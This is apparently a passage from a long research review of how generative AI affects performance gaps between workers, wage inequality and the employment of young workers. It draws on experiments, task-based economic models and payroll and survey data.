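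The consulting study tested this danger. Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave some consultants a business case designed to be too hard for GPT-4, which required combining figures from a spreadsheet with information from interviews. Without AI, 84.5% reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI, according to a summary by Business Data Solutions (2026), *Dell'Acqua et al.* Even highly trained consultants trusted wrong answers that looked convincing. These figures support the part of the argument that AI can do harm when users can't judge its output, but they don't show whether the weaker consultants trusted wrong answers more often.

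Dang and Nguyen tried to remove the burden in a first-year economics course at a UK university. The lecturer used Google's NotebookLM, which answers only from documents the user uploads, to turn course materials into podcasts, lists of questions and study guides. A teaching assistant, whom the students knew by name, checked and corrected them all before release. Only the second half of the course had these materials, so the researchers compared the change in students' marks between the two halves with the corresponding change in the previous year's class.

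The materials were associated with an extra 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three-quarters of that gain came from the bottom fifth of marks. The share of marks below 60%, a boundary that many graduate employers use to screen applicants, was 24.7 percentage points lower than expected without them. The average gain weakens if the researchers remove the lowest marks from the earlier class, but the effect at the 60% boundary remains. No group received the same materials without the checking, so weak students might have gained just as much from unchecked materials or from any extra revision aid. Students may also have moved revision time from the first half of the course to the second.

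Other explanations fit the table too. In customer support and business writing, researchers measured performance on the task that AI helped with, whereas in Kenya they measured profit, which also depends on rivals, customers and luck. A researcher's comment on Lichtinger's *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, an essay about these experiments, distinguishes well-defined problems, where AI is more likely to be right and users can more easily tell whether it is, from open-ended ones. The same researcher reports an experiment in which weak performers improved with AI and strong ones declined, and suggests that people who already know a subject struggle to integrate a lot of new information. That could be another reason why the best support workers got slightly worse.

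Anand and Idan's experiment comes closest to testing the judgement explanation. They gave some learners conceptual maps, which show how the ideas in a subject connect, and the results became less spread out. This suggests that people can use AI more evenly if someone else supplies part of the structure. The cleanest test would vary only how much judgement a single task requires, and nobody has done this yet.

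### Whether the gains last without the tool

Levelling could last after people stop using AI if it teaches them, but the old gap should return if it only does the work for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this using outages of the software company's tool, which lasted minutes or hours. During an outage, workers who had used the tool for about three months still handled chats faster than before they first got it. Those who had used it for only a month were hardly any faster, as one would expect if they were learning gradually. The improvement appeared only among workers who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start.

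This evidence is encouraging but limited. Outages were rare, and customers who wrote during one may have had easier problems. The economists could measure only how long those chats lasted, not whether the customers got a solution.

Cruces and colleagues tested whether the gains lasted by taking the assistant away and immediately asking everyone questions about the business problem they had just worked on. People who had used AI did no worse than the others, and in the less educated group, access to AI raised scores by 0.171 standard deviations. The gap between the education groups was 0.200 among people who had used the assistant, compared with 0.300 among those who had never had it. That is a reduction of at most a third, which could easily be due to chance, whereas AI had closed three-quarters of the gap in the main task. The questions also covered only the problem people had just worked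 on, so we can't tell from them whether people became better at solving new ones.

People who put in more effort did much better on the follow-up. Among participants who had asked the assistant for help with much of the task, Cruces and colleagues found that those who spent a long time on it scored 0.732 standard deviations on the follow-up, against 0.065 for those who finished quickly, though both groups had handed in equally good replies. Participants chose how long to spend, so more motivated people may have both spent longer and scored higher. Age, education and work experience don't explain the difference.

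In a school mathematics experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems but then did worse in the exam, when they no longer had it. Dang and Nguyen note that a version with safeguards, which acted as a tutor, largely avoided the harm. The support workers had an advantage over these students because they saw how the customer responded each time they sent a suggested reply, while a student who copies an answer gets no such feedback.

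This helps explain the debate results. Students could use ChatGPT only before the debate, so their performance depended on what they had learned. If stronger students learn more from the same AI conversation, AI could narrow performance gaps while people are using it but widen them on tasks they still have to do alone.

### Whether AI agents change the pattern

The tools in the levelling experiments suggested a message or wrote a draft. When an AI agent does the whole assignment, the worker mainly describes the goal, steers the agent when it goes wrong and judges the result. Those skills favoured stronger people in the experiments above, so agents could weaken or reverse levelling. But a sufficiently reliable agent could strengthen levelling, since workers would have little left to correct.

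Whether AI narrows or widens the gap between workers depends partly on whether those who are better at one task are also better at others. Suppose two analysts both write code and check results, and an AI agent takes over the coding. If one analyst was better at both tasks, the gap between them shrinks because coding no longer counts. If one was better at coding and the other at checking, they may have been equal before, and a gap opens once only checking counts. That gap closes again if a later agent also checks its own work reliably. Cruces and colleagues cite a model by Benzell and Myers in which inequality could fall and then rise, or rise and then fall, as AI improves.

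The 2026 evidence on agents is much thinner than the evidence on chat assistants. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent for a realistic data-analysis task. Experts broke the agent's plans into parts, steered it and questioned its results, while novices pasted in the task and accepted what came back. Expertise affected the validity of the analysis, and the person's ability to explain and defend it, more than how complete the finished report looked. A manager who glanced at the reports might therefore think the agent had closed the gap between experts and novices. Twenty people are too few to measure the remaining gap, but the pattern matches the earlier studies in which judgement mattered.

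An industrial trial found that agents may not help at all at first. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), robotics developers tried an agent on two separate days. With it, they didn't complete more tasks, finish sooner or produce software that worked better. The researchers had expected it to help because a language model had performed key steps of these tasks well in their earlier, tidier tests. They concluded that the developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor. By the second day, the code written with the agent had caught up somewhat with the code written without it in quality and readability, but it mostly still didn't work as well.

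Experience with AI could increase a worker's gains from it, even if experience in the job reduces them. The support tool put suggestions on the screen and took only three hours of training, so workers needed little skill to use it. Agents take practice, so a junior developer who has worked with them for a year might gain more than a senior one who has just started.

In its report on learning curves, Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, compared newer and long-standing users in a sample of conversations from one week in February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Long-standing users might ask for easier things, so the company also compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, which reduced the difference to about 3 points. The difference was about 4 points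 when it also allowed for country, model and type of use. The long-standing users worked back and forth with Claude more often and were less likely to hand over a task outright, much like the experts in the data-analysis study.

That doesn't prove that practice made them better. The earliest users may have been more skilled to begin with, and people who got poor results may have given up before six months. Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so its ratings may also favour users who write in a way that it recognises as clear. Most importantly, the figures compare users by their time on the platform and don't measure how good they are at their jobs, so they can't show whether novices in an occupation gain more or less than experts.

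Some newer tools still help less proficient workers most. AI scribes, which write up doctors' notes, save the most time for doctors who were slow at paperwork and very little for those who were already efficient, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a review of research on AI agents. Writing up notes is a well-defined task, and doctors can check the result because they were in the room. Novices who use an agent to analyse data may have no independent way to tell whether the answer is right.

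## Do smaller gaps in performance lead to smaller gaps in pay?

AI helped the weakest workers most at the software company's support centre, but pay also depends on how much customers spend on the work, how much of it machines do, and how many other people could do it. The experiments hold these other factors constant.

GovAI's warning that these studies compare people who do the same job also applies inside a single firm. Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini point out that everyone in the experiments does the same task, whereas juniors and seniors usually do different ones. A first-year lawyer drafts memos, which AI can also draft, while a partner looks after clients. If both wrote the same memo with AI, the junior would probably improve more, but the firm might then need fewer juniors. Researchers also give AI to people who already have the work, so they never observe an employer cutting a position,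 leaving a vacancy unfilled or running a smaller team.

### How tasks determine pay

Economists study these effects with the task model, which treats an occupation as a set of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. In a simple version, average pay in an occupation equals total income, times the share of that income spent on the occupation's work, times the share of that spending that goes to workers instead of machines, divided by the number of workers. The formula doesn't include how evenly those workers perform. AI changes average pay if it raises total income, shifts spending toward or away from the occupation, takes over tasks, or lets more people do the job.

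Suppose total income stays at 100. Twenty analysts share 40 and eighty clerks share 60, so an analyst earns 2.67 times as much as a clerk. The table shows three things AI could do.

| | Analyst's pay | Clerk's pay | Pay ratio | Income of AI's owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 2.00 | 0.75 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Simplification lets ten clerks become analysts | 1.33 | 0.86 | 1.56 | 0 |
| AI takes a third of the clerks' income | 2.00 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 20 |
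| AI takes half of the analysts' income | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 20 |

When ten clerks become analysts, their pay rises by 78%. The seventy who stay clerks earn 14% more, because fewer people share the spending on clerical work. The original analysts lose a third of their pay, although they perform as well as before.

The pay ratio is lowest when half of the analysts' income, 20, goes to the owners of the AI. The gap narrows only because analysts are paid less, and no worker earns more than before. If the analysts themselves own the AI, each receives 1 in pay and 1 as an owner, so each analyst's total income is still 2.67 times a clerk's.

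Holding total income at 100 leaves out AI's main benefit, that people can produce more. Growth can make up for lost tasks, but it may have to be large. If AI cut the clerks' income by a third, total income would have to grow by half, to 150, to make them as well off as before. The example also assumes that buyers always spend 40% of their money on analysis, an assumption that becomes important later.

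### Expertise keeps rivals out

Simplifying the work lowers the analysts' pay because part of that pay came from scarcity. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) argue that expertise affects wages both by letting a worker produce something valuable and by keeping out people who don't have it. They assume that employers can't easily split up a job, so everyone in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that machines don't. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy ones, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and pay rises.

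Their main example is a pair of office jobs that computers changed in the late 20th century. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping, the simple part of their work, and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost the skilled part of theirs, such as computing prices and checking stock against specifications, and kept counting and stocking shelves. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 after inflation. The number of inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

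Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They measured a task's expertise by how many words in its description are rare and belong to a particular field. The pattern helps explain why computers reduced employment in many routine office and factory jobs but often raised pay in them. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that employment may instead have fallen because customers wanted little more bookkeeping once computers made it cheap.

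Autor and Thompson's later essay, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), applies this reasoning to current changes. If they are right, exposure to AI can't predict whether pay in an occupation will rise or fall, because pay may rise in one occupation and fall in another that loses the same share of its tasks. The levelling experiments suggest that AI often supplies expertise, which would open jobs to more people and lower the pay of those already doing them.

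### A model in which AI narrows wage gaps

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how far this could go. In its model, workers have five kinds of skill (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), and each task requires a certain level of each on a scale from 1 to 7. A worker who is one point short in one skill produces 4.3% less at that task, and by the model's formula a worker two points short produces about 16% less. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, the worker who was two points short produces about 14% more, while a worker who already met the requirement produces the same amount.

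Workers choose occupations by weighing pay against what they would learn. They learn from tasks somewhat above their current skills, so they learn less from easier tasks. As workers move between occupations, the number in each changes, and so does pay.

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model with a US survey that tested people's skills when they were young and followed their jobs and wages from age 25 until 2022. They took 19,530 tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and asked several language models how AI would affect each one under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves workers 25% of their time on average and can do 22% of tasks by itself. The most common drop in a skill requirement is one point.

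In this scenario, average wages rise by 28% and the 90-10 ratio falls by 24%. The ratio falls by 13% with slow progress and by 33% with rapid progress. Workers at the bottom gain most, and those at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing. Pay rises most in building cleaning and maintenance, which loses workers to jobs that AI has made easier to enter. Workers move into new fields much as the clerks became analysts, and architecture, engineering and science attract the most newcomers and have the largest falls in relative pay.

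In the model, augmentation raises average wages by 22% and automation raises them by another 8%, but neither changes relative pay much. Simplification accounts for nearly all the narrowing of the pay gap, but it lowers average wages by about 3% because people build up less skill in easier jobs. Without simplification, inequality would rise slightly.

Althoff and Reichardt also allowed for the cost of starting to use AI, including training and reorganising work. From surveys of who used AI at work in 2024, they estimated this cost at 28% of output for the quarter of workers who learn most slowly and 22% for the quarter who learn fastest. With these costs, the 90-10 ratio still falls by 15%, but average wages rise by only 0.3%, so some better-paid workers almost certainly end up earning less than they would have without AI. Althoff and Reichardt consider this estimate conservative because they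 expect the costs to fall as the technology matures.

### What the result depends on

The model assumes perfect competition, in which employers pay each worker exactly what that worker adds to output, so they can't keep any of the gain when a weaker worker improves. It also assumes that everyone who leaves an occupation finds a job in another, and it includes only wages. It treats every change of occupation as equivalent to a 29% wage loss, regardless of how hard it is to get a licence in a particular profession.

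The ratings matter even more because the narrowing comes almost entirely from how the language models rated skill requirements. Althoff and Reichardt found that the models' ratings of time savings and automation agreed well with human ratings. For simplification, their best check uses job advertisements. In occupations that the models rated as more simplified, employers' demands for specialised knowledge followed the same trend as in other occupations until 2022, then fell sharply. This suggests that the models identified the right occupations, though it doesn't show that lower requirements reduced pay gaps.

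The language models predicted that AI would simplify time management, writing, judgement and critical thinking the most. The prediction for writing fits the experiments well, but the one for judgement doesn't, because the Kenyan business owners and the consultants still had to judge the AI's advice for themselves. If AI makes good judgement more important in many jobs, the model would predict much less narrowing, or none.

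### Why a similar model finds wider gaps

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, also used O*NET and ratings by language models, but they concluded that wage gaps would probably widen. Their model covers 923 occupations, and people can work only in those whose minimum level of expertise they meet. AI lowers many of these minimums and makes people in each occupation more productive.

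The measure of inequality here is the variance of the logarithm of wages, which is 0 when everyone earns the same. It was 0.201 before AI. Lower entry barriers alone reduce it to 0.187, and productivity gains alone raise it to 0.253. Together they raise it to 0.230, so the productivity gains outweigh the extra competition from lower barriers.

AI saves more time in occupations that need more expertise, which tend to be better paid. Few people are close to qualifying for the most demanding jobs, so making one of these jobs somewhat easier lets in hardly anyone new, whereas a similar change in an upper-middle occupation lets in many people. The very best-paid workers therefore become more productive without facing much new competition.

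The two models may differ most in their elasticity of substitution between occupations, which measures how readily buyers switch from one occupation's output to another's when prices change. At an elasticity of 1, buyers spend a fixed share of their money on each occupation, as in the example of the analysts and clerks. Above 1, they spend more on an occupation when its output gets cheaper. Althoff and Reichardt use 1.57, and Hosseini and Lichtinger use 5.

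Suppose AI makes analysts 20% more productive and lets 50% more people work as analysts, while nothing changes for clerks. Both models use the same wage formula, which gives the following effect on analysts' pay relative to clerks' pay.

| | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 1.57 | Elasticity of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts become 20% more productive | 0% | +7% | +16% |
| The number of analysts grows by half | −33% | −23% | −8% |
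| Both | −33% | −17% | +7% |

When the elasticity is high, higher productivity raises pay more and new competition lowers it less. The same change in technology therefore narrows the pay gap at an elasticity of 1.57 and widens it at 5.

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's own estimates, too, the effect on pay depends on the elasticity. Under simplifying assumptions, they find that pay will rise more steeply with the expertise a job requires if one quantity exceeds another. The first is the rate at which AI's productivity gains increase with expertise, multiplied by the elasticity minus one. The second is the rate at which the proportional growth in the pool of qualified people increases with expertise. At an elasticity of 5, the two are 0.14 and 0.13, so the pay gap would widen only slightly. At 1.57, they would be 0.02 and 0.13, and the gap would narrow. The two are equal at an elasticity of about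 4.7.

Published estimates are closer to the lower figure. Althoff and Reichardt took the midpoint of two estimates, 1.34 and 1.81. Hosseini and Lichtinger describe 5 only as a standard value, and note that estimates for skilled and unskilled labour usually lie between 1.4 and 2. The true number may be higher for Hosseini and Lichtinger's 923 detailed occupations than for Althoff and Reichardt's 93 broad groups, since buyers can replace a tax preparer with a bookkeeper more easily than with a nurse. But a value near 5 needs better evidence than Hosseini and Lichtinger give, so their finding of wider gaps is weakly supported.

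They also leave out inequality within occupations, where the levelling experiments found narrower gaps. Including it would probably move their result closer to Althoff and Reichardt's. But the models also differ on who becomes more productive. Althoff and Reichardt find that augmentation raises pay by similar percentages across the wage scale, so in their model simplification has less widening to offset.

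Hosseini and Lichtinger also used a second version of their model to estimate how quickly people would move into easier occupations, given how long retraining takes and how often Americans change jobs. In this version, AI cuts the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89, and the variance of log wages eventually falls by about 9%. Half of that fall happens within five years and 80% within nine. The estimate leaves out productivity gains, which don't require anyone to change occupation. If those gains reach pay sooner, wage gaps could widen for some years before they narrow.

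### When AI takes tasks from the better paid

Hosseini and Lichtinger's main estimates leave out the effect of firms using AI in place of workers. When they added it, the result ranged from a large rise in inequality to a fall, depending on numbers that nobody has measured well. As with the analysts and clerks, much depends on whose tasks AI takes.

*AI Adoption and Inequality* (Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, 2025), a study for the International Monetary Fund, estimated whose tasks AI is likely to take in Britain. It defined exposed occupations as those most open to AI that together make up 30% of all hours worked. Over 60% of workers in the top tenth by income have an exposed job, compared with fewer than 20% in the bottom tenth. The pattern was the reverse for the routine automation of past decades.

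They then assumed that AI would raise the share of income going to capital by as much as automation did between 1980 and 2014. In their model, wages fall for many high earners, who lose tasks to AI, and rise for low earners, who benefit from a more productive economy. The Gini coefficient for wages falls by 1.73 points on a scale of 100. The Gini for wealth rises by 7.18 points, because demand for capital raises its return and high earners own most capital, especially shares. In the same model, the earlier automation raised the Gini by 2.05 points for wages and 6.89 for wealth.

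AI may also make the remaining work of these high earners more valuable. When Rockall and colleagues allowed for this, the fall in the wage Gini shrank to 0.22 points, while wealth inequality rose about as much as before. It is therefore uncertain whether AI would raise or lower wage inequality, but the rise in wealth inequality is much more robust within their model. The size of both effects depends on their assumption about how much income will shift to capital, which is a scenario and not a forecast.

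Wage gaps may narrow under both Althoff and Reichardt's main estimate and this one, but for nearly opposite reasons. In theirs, low-paid workers gain by moving into better jobs. In this one, nobody can change occupation, and the gap narrows largely because high earners lose tasks. A fall in the 90-10 ratio would look much the same in either case, but a cleaner who becomes a technician is in a very different position from one whose manager takes a pay cut.

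The workers whom AI replaces don't have to be well paid, either. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) treats some workers as perfect substitutes for AI, so no employer will pay them more than the AI costs. Their wages fall as AI spreads, while workers with skills that AI can't replace pull ahead, and wage inequality grows throughout the transition. The result differs so sharply from Althoff and Reichardt's mainly because AI doesn't make the winners' jobs simple enough for the losers to enter.

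### Winners and losers in the same occupation

Averages for an occupation can hide large differences among the people in it. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, estimated workers' skills at 38 kinds of task from their job choices and earnings. In their model, workers freed from one task spend that time on the job's other tasks. If AI takes over document processing, a lawyer who excelled at it loses, while a colleague who is better with clients gains.

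They applied this to language models automating information processing, which affects office and administrative jobs most. People who chose these jobs because they were good at processing information tend to leave and take large pay cuts. Those who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating work stay and earn more. The largest gains go to people who had stayed out of these occupations because they were weak at the tasks AI now does. Average pay in the most exposed occupations rises, mainly because different people now work there.

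An occupation's average wage can therefore rise while many of the people who used to work in it end up worse off. Freund and Mann kept the price of each occupation's output fixed to isolate these effects. Their model leaves out what happens when the price of office work falls, so it doesn't estimate the overall effect on inequality.

Benzell and Myers (2025), in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, examine whether gaps between workers in the same job would stay narrower as AI improves. Of the ten experiments they classify, seven found narrower gaps and three found wider ones. In their model, a worker uses AI only for tasks it does better than the worker would, and the other tasks still depend on the worker's own skill.

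Suppose a job has two tasks, and a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at the two tasks. A weak worker has a skill of 4 at both tasks and produces 4, while a strong worker has a skill of 9 at both and produces 9. An AI tool with a skill of 9 at the first task helps only the weak worker, whose output rises to 6, so the gap falls from 5 to 3. A better tool, with a skill of 36 at that task, raises the weak worker's output to 12 and the strong worker's to 18, so the gap grows to 6.

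That reversal depends partly on how one measures inequality. Benzell and Myers use the difference in output, which rises from 3 to 6, but the strong worker produces 1.5 times as much as the weak one with either tool. The ratio would start to widen again only if skill at one task compensated less for weakness at the other than it does in this formula. If output depended almost entirely on the task a worker does worst, a strong worker's advantage at the second task would matter nearly as much as it did before AI.

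As with the two analysts who wrote code and checked results, it also matters whether the same people are good at both tasks. Benzell and Myers found a correlation of 0.61 between the mathematics and verbal scores of 1,618 Americans who had taken the SAT, a college entrance test. They think this explains why AI tools have narrowed gaps in most experiments so far, since the tools were better than the weakest workers but not yet better than the best. The correlation may be weaker or even negative within a single firm, because a firm that hires people of similar overall ability will employ some who are better at analysis and others who are better with clients. The same tool could therefore narrow gaps across the whole workforce but widen them within the firm.

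## What do pay and employment data show so far?

Economists now have more than three years of payroll records, tax data and surveys since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Total employment has held up, even in the occupations most exposed to AI. But in those occupations, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen relative to both older workers and people their age in other jobs. Pay has changed much less. Economists still disagree about how much AI contributed to these changes.

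### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed US evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. It sorts occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, using ratings of thousands of work tasks. A task counts fully if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software to do so.

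Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a gap of 19%, because 89% of the starting level is 19% less than 110%. Nearly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no similar pattern. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in exposed jobs grew by about 10%.

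There are fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Since 2022, hiring and departure rates have both fallen across the ADP sample. Young workers' departure rates dropped no less in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure, but a gap in hiring rates opened between the two groups of occupations.

Official data give a less definite answer about how much of young workers' relative losses hiring explains. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) show that the share depends on how one treats people who join and leave a firm within the same three months. Hiring explains about a fifth of the losses if these people count as both hires and departures, and about three-fifths if they count as neither.

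The decline was largest in occupations where people use AI to replace work. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its Claude models hand tasks over to the AI or work on them with it. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less, and the link weakened steadily with age. Where people mostly worked with the AI, the youngest workers did no worse, and employment of people over 40 grew slightly faster. The measure is rough because Claude itself sorted the conversations into these types.

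Pay changed little by comparison. Among people who stayed at the same firm, base pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this wasn't limited to young workers. Starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. Firms may adjust hiring before wages. Or, consistent with Autor and Thompson's theory of expertise, AI may be raising pay in some jobs by removing the easy tasks and lowering it in others by removing the hard ones, so that the effects cancel out.

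### How much of the gap AI explains

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew 18 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. They do not claim that AI caused the gap. Their biggest difficulty is separating the effect of AI from that of education, because exposed occupations employ many more graduates, and no occupation in the least exposed group has a graduate share above 35%. Adjusting for each occupation's graduate share cuts the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly distinguishable from zero.

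It isn't obvious which figure is more accurate. If AI replaces what people learn at college, adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect, and the larger figure is closer to the truth. If young graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is more accurate. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, and there it extends to workers up to age 30, so problems specific to graduates can't explain all of it.

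Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, their employment of young workers rose relative to the least exposed jobs, by about 13 points by mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 took exposed jobs below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, so the fall was more than a return to normal. Rising interest rates explain almost none of the later fall, and excluding technology firms changes it little. Remote work is harder to rule out. Using online professional profiles and job adverts, Lambert and Schindler found that it accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring.

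The American Community Survey, a large official survey, shows a gap of only 2 points between the most and least exposed groups from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differ mostly on education, health and public administration. Part of the discrepancy may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses. ADP's sample also leans towards large firms, so some of the young workers missing from its data may have found jobs at small or new firms outside the sample.

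Meng and Chen found a different pattern over time in another official source, the monthly Current Population Survey. Until mid-2025, employment of young workers in exposed jobs almost matched what the trends for other groups would imply. From July 2025 to September 2026, it was about 12% lower. But the number of young people in those jobs had barely changed since 2022, while other groups had grown. When Meng and Chen gave every combination of occupation and state equal weight, the 12% gap shrank to about 2% and could easily be due to chance.

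They also asked whether young workers had lost ground in the same industries before. The table shows changes in employment, in log points (one log point is about 1%), for workers aged 22 to 24 and 35 to 44 in 21 states. The last row is young workers' change in exposed industries minus their change in other industries, minus the same difference for older workers.

| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | 2022 to 2025 |
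|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Relative loss of the young | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

Young workers' employment fell about as much relative to older workers' after the 2001 and 2008 recessions, when generative AI can't have been the cause, so the relative loss alone is poor evidence that AI is responsible. This time, however, older workers' employment has held steady or grown, and young workers' relative loss is far outside the range that Meng and Chen found in earlier periods without a recession.

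Some of this gap may arise because young workers are doing badly across whole sectors that happen to contain many exposed industries, whether or not those industries use AI. Labelling industries as exposed at random almost never produced a gap this large, but shuffling the labels only within broad sectors produced one about 12% of the time.

### Firms that use AI and firms that don't

Exposure measures what AI could do in a job, so a more direct test compares firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) makes this comparison using résumés and job adverts covering nearly 62 million US workers at 285,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm advertised for staff to integrate AI into its work. From early 2023, junior hiring slowed sharply at adopters while senior employment kept growing,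 according to a summary by AI World.

The slowdown in junior hiring began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is early for firms to have reorganised around it. Firms that recruit AI specialists may also have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors, such as having taken on too many people during the pandemic boom. Using job adverts to identify firms that use AI probably misses most of those where staff just use a chatbot.

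Danish data avoid this last problem and point the other way. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided chatbots and trained staff, 93% of workers had used one at work and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day.

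Two years after ChatGPT's release, people who used chatbots had the same earnings and hours as comparable people who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users and of those who reported large gains in productivity. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. This is what one would expect if output can rise without the employer paying more, as in the earlier example of a worker who gets twice as much done.

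Humlum and Vestergaard also found that employment of young workers fell in exposed occupations in Denmark. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at those that didn't, which is hard to reconcile with Hosseini and Lichtinger's result. Strict employment law doesn't explain the difference, because Danish firms can hire and dismiss workers about as easily as American ones.

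Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't would miss some of its effects. If one accounting firm uses AI to win clients from a rival, the rival may hire fewer juniors, so the jobs disappear at the firm that didn't adopt it. Employers might also hold back on hiring because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they use it. And the Danish records end in December 2024, before the gap appeared in the American monthly survey. Within the United States, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell most, by about 19%, in the states where people use Claude most. States with heavy use differ in other ways too, but this is the pattern one would expect if AI were part of the cause.

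Evidence from other countries is similarly mixed. Meng and Chen report that Palladino and colleagues found French employers hired fewer young people on permanent contracts in jobs highly exposed to AI, but that fewer such contracts ended. DG Trésor, the economics department of the French finance ministry, considers it too early to tell AI's total effect on employment and notes that firms sometimes blame AI for redundancies they are making for other reasons. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d’un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l’IA* found little evidence of a large effect but some signs that people find it harder to get jobs in the most exposed occupations.

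### The value of education and experience

Pay gaps within an occupation could change even if its average pay does not. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, looked for such changes in US wage data from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, which includes lawyers and software developers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes truck drivers and waiters.

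Before ChatGPT, each extra year of schooling went with about 7.5 log points more pay among people in the same AI-exposed occupation. Afterwards, this difference fell by 0.55 log points relative to the least exposed occupations, where it stayed at 1.7 log points. In an exposed occupation, four more years of schooling used to go with about 35% more pay and now go with about 32%.

Their explanation is that AI supplies the kind of knowledge that schools teach. If pay is proportional to the written-down knowledge a worker can use, a worker with 16 units of it earns a third more than one with 12. If AI gives both another 10 units, they have 26 and 22, and the advantage falls to 18%. Both may produce more than before, but schooling makes less difference.

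Knowledge that people gain through practice should become more valuable if AI can't supply it. Levy Yeyati and colleagues found that the return to one more year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for workers three years into their careers, didn't change noticeably at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 at 25 years. They suggest that the return fell for older workers because some of their knowledge is about ways of working that AI has replaced.

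They describe this as a shift in favour of less experienced workers, but beginners don't gain from it. Each early year of experience raises pay by more, which widens the gap between a newcomer and a colleague with ten years in the job. Together, their estimates imply that a worker with 16 years of schooling in an occupation exposed to AI earns about 5% less after three years of experience than they otherwise would, and about 3% less after 15.

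Several things weaken the result on schooling. Since April 2023, the survey has recorded the highest earners' pay as an average that changes every month instead of a fixed cap. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat these people as earning at least a certain amount, and they get nearly the same result (0.53) when they apply the old cap to all years. If they take the recorded averages at face value, the fall in the return shrinks to 0.09. Absawy, using the same survey, found that the education premium rose, which Levy Yeyati and colleagues attribute partly to this change. They also found a similar fall between two groups of occupations with low exposure, though that decline had begun before ChatGPT. The largest drop came in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when firms had barely begun to use it.

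He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a stronger effect in the same direction in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*. They averaged the pay and education requirements in 5 million job adverts from 2018 to 2024 by neighbourhood. After 2022, advertised pay fell by about 14% for each standard deviation of a neighbourhood's AI exposure in 2018. They also found that exposure was associated with higher pay where adverts required little education, and with lower pay where they required a master's degree or more.

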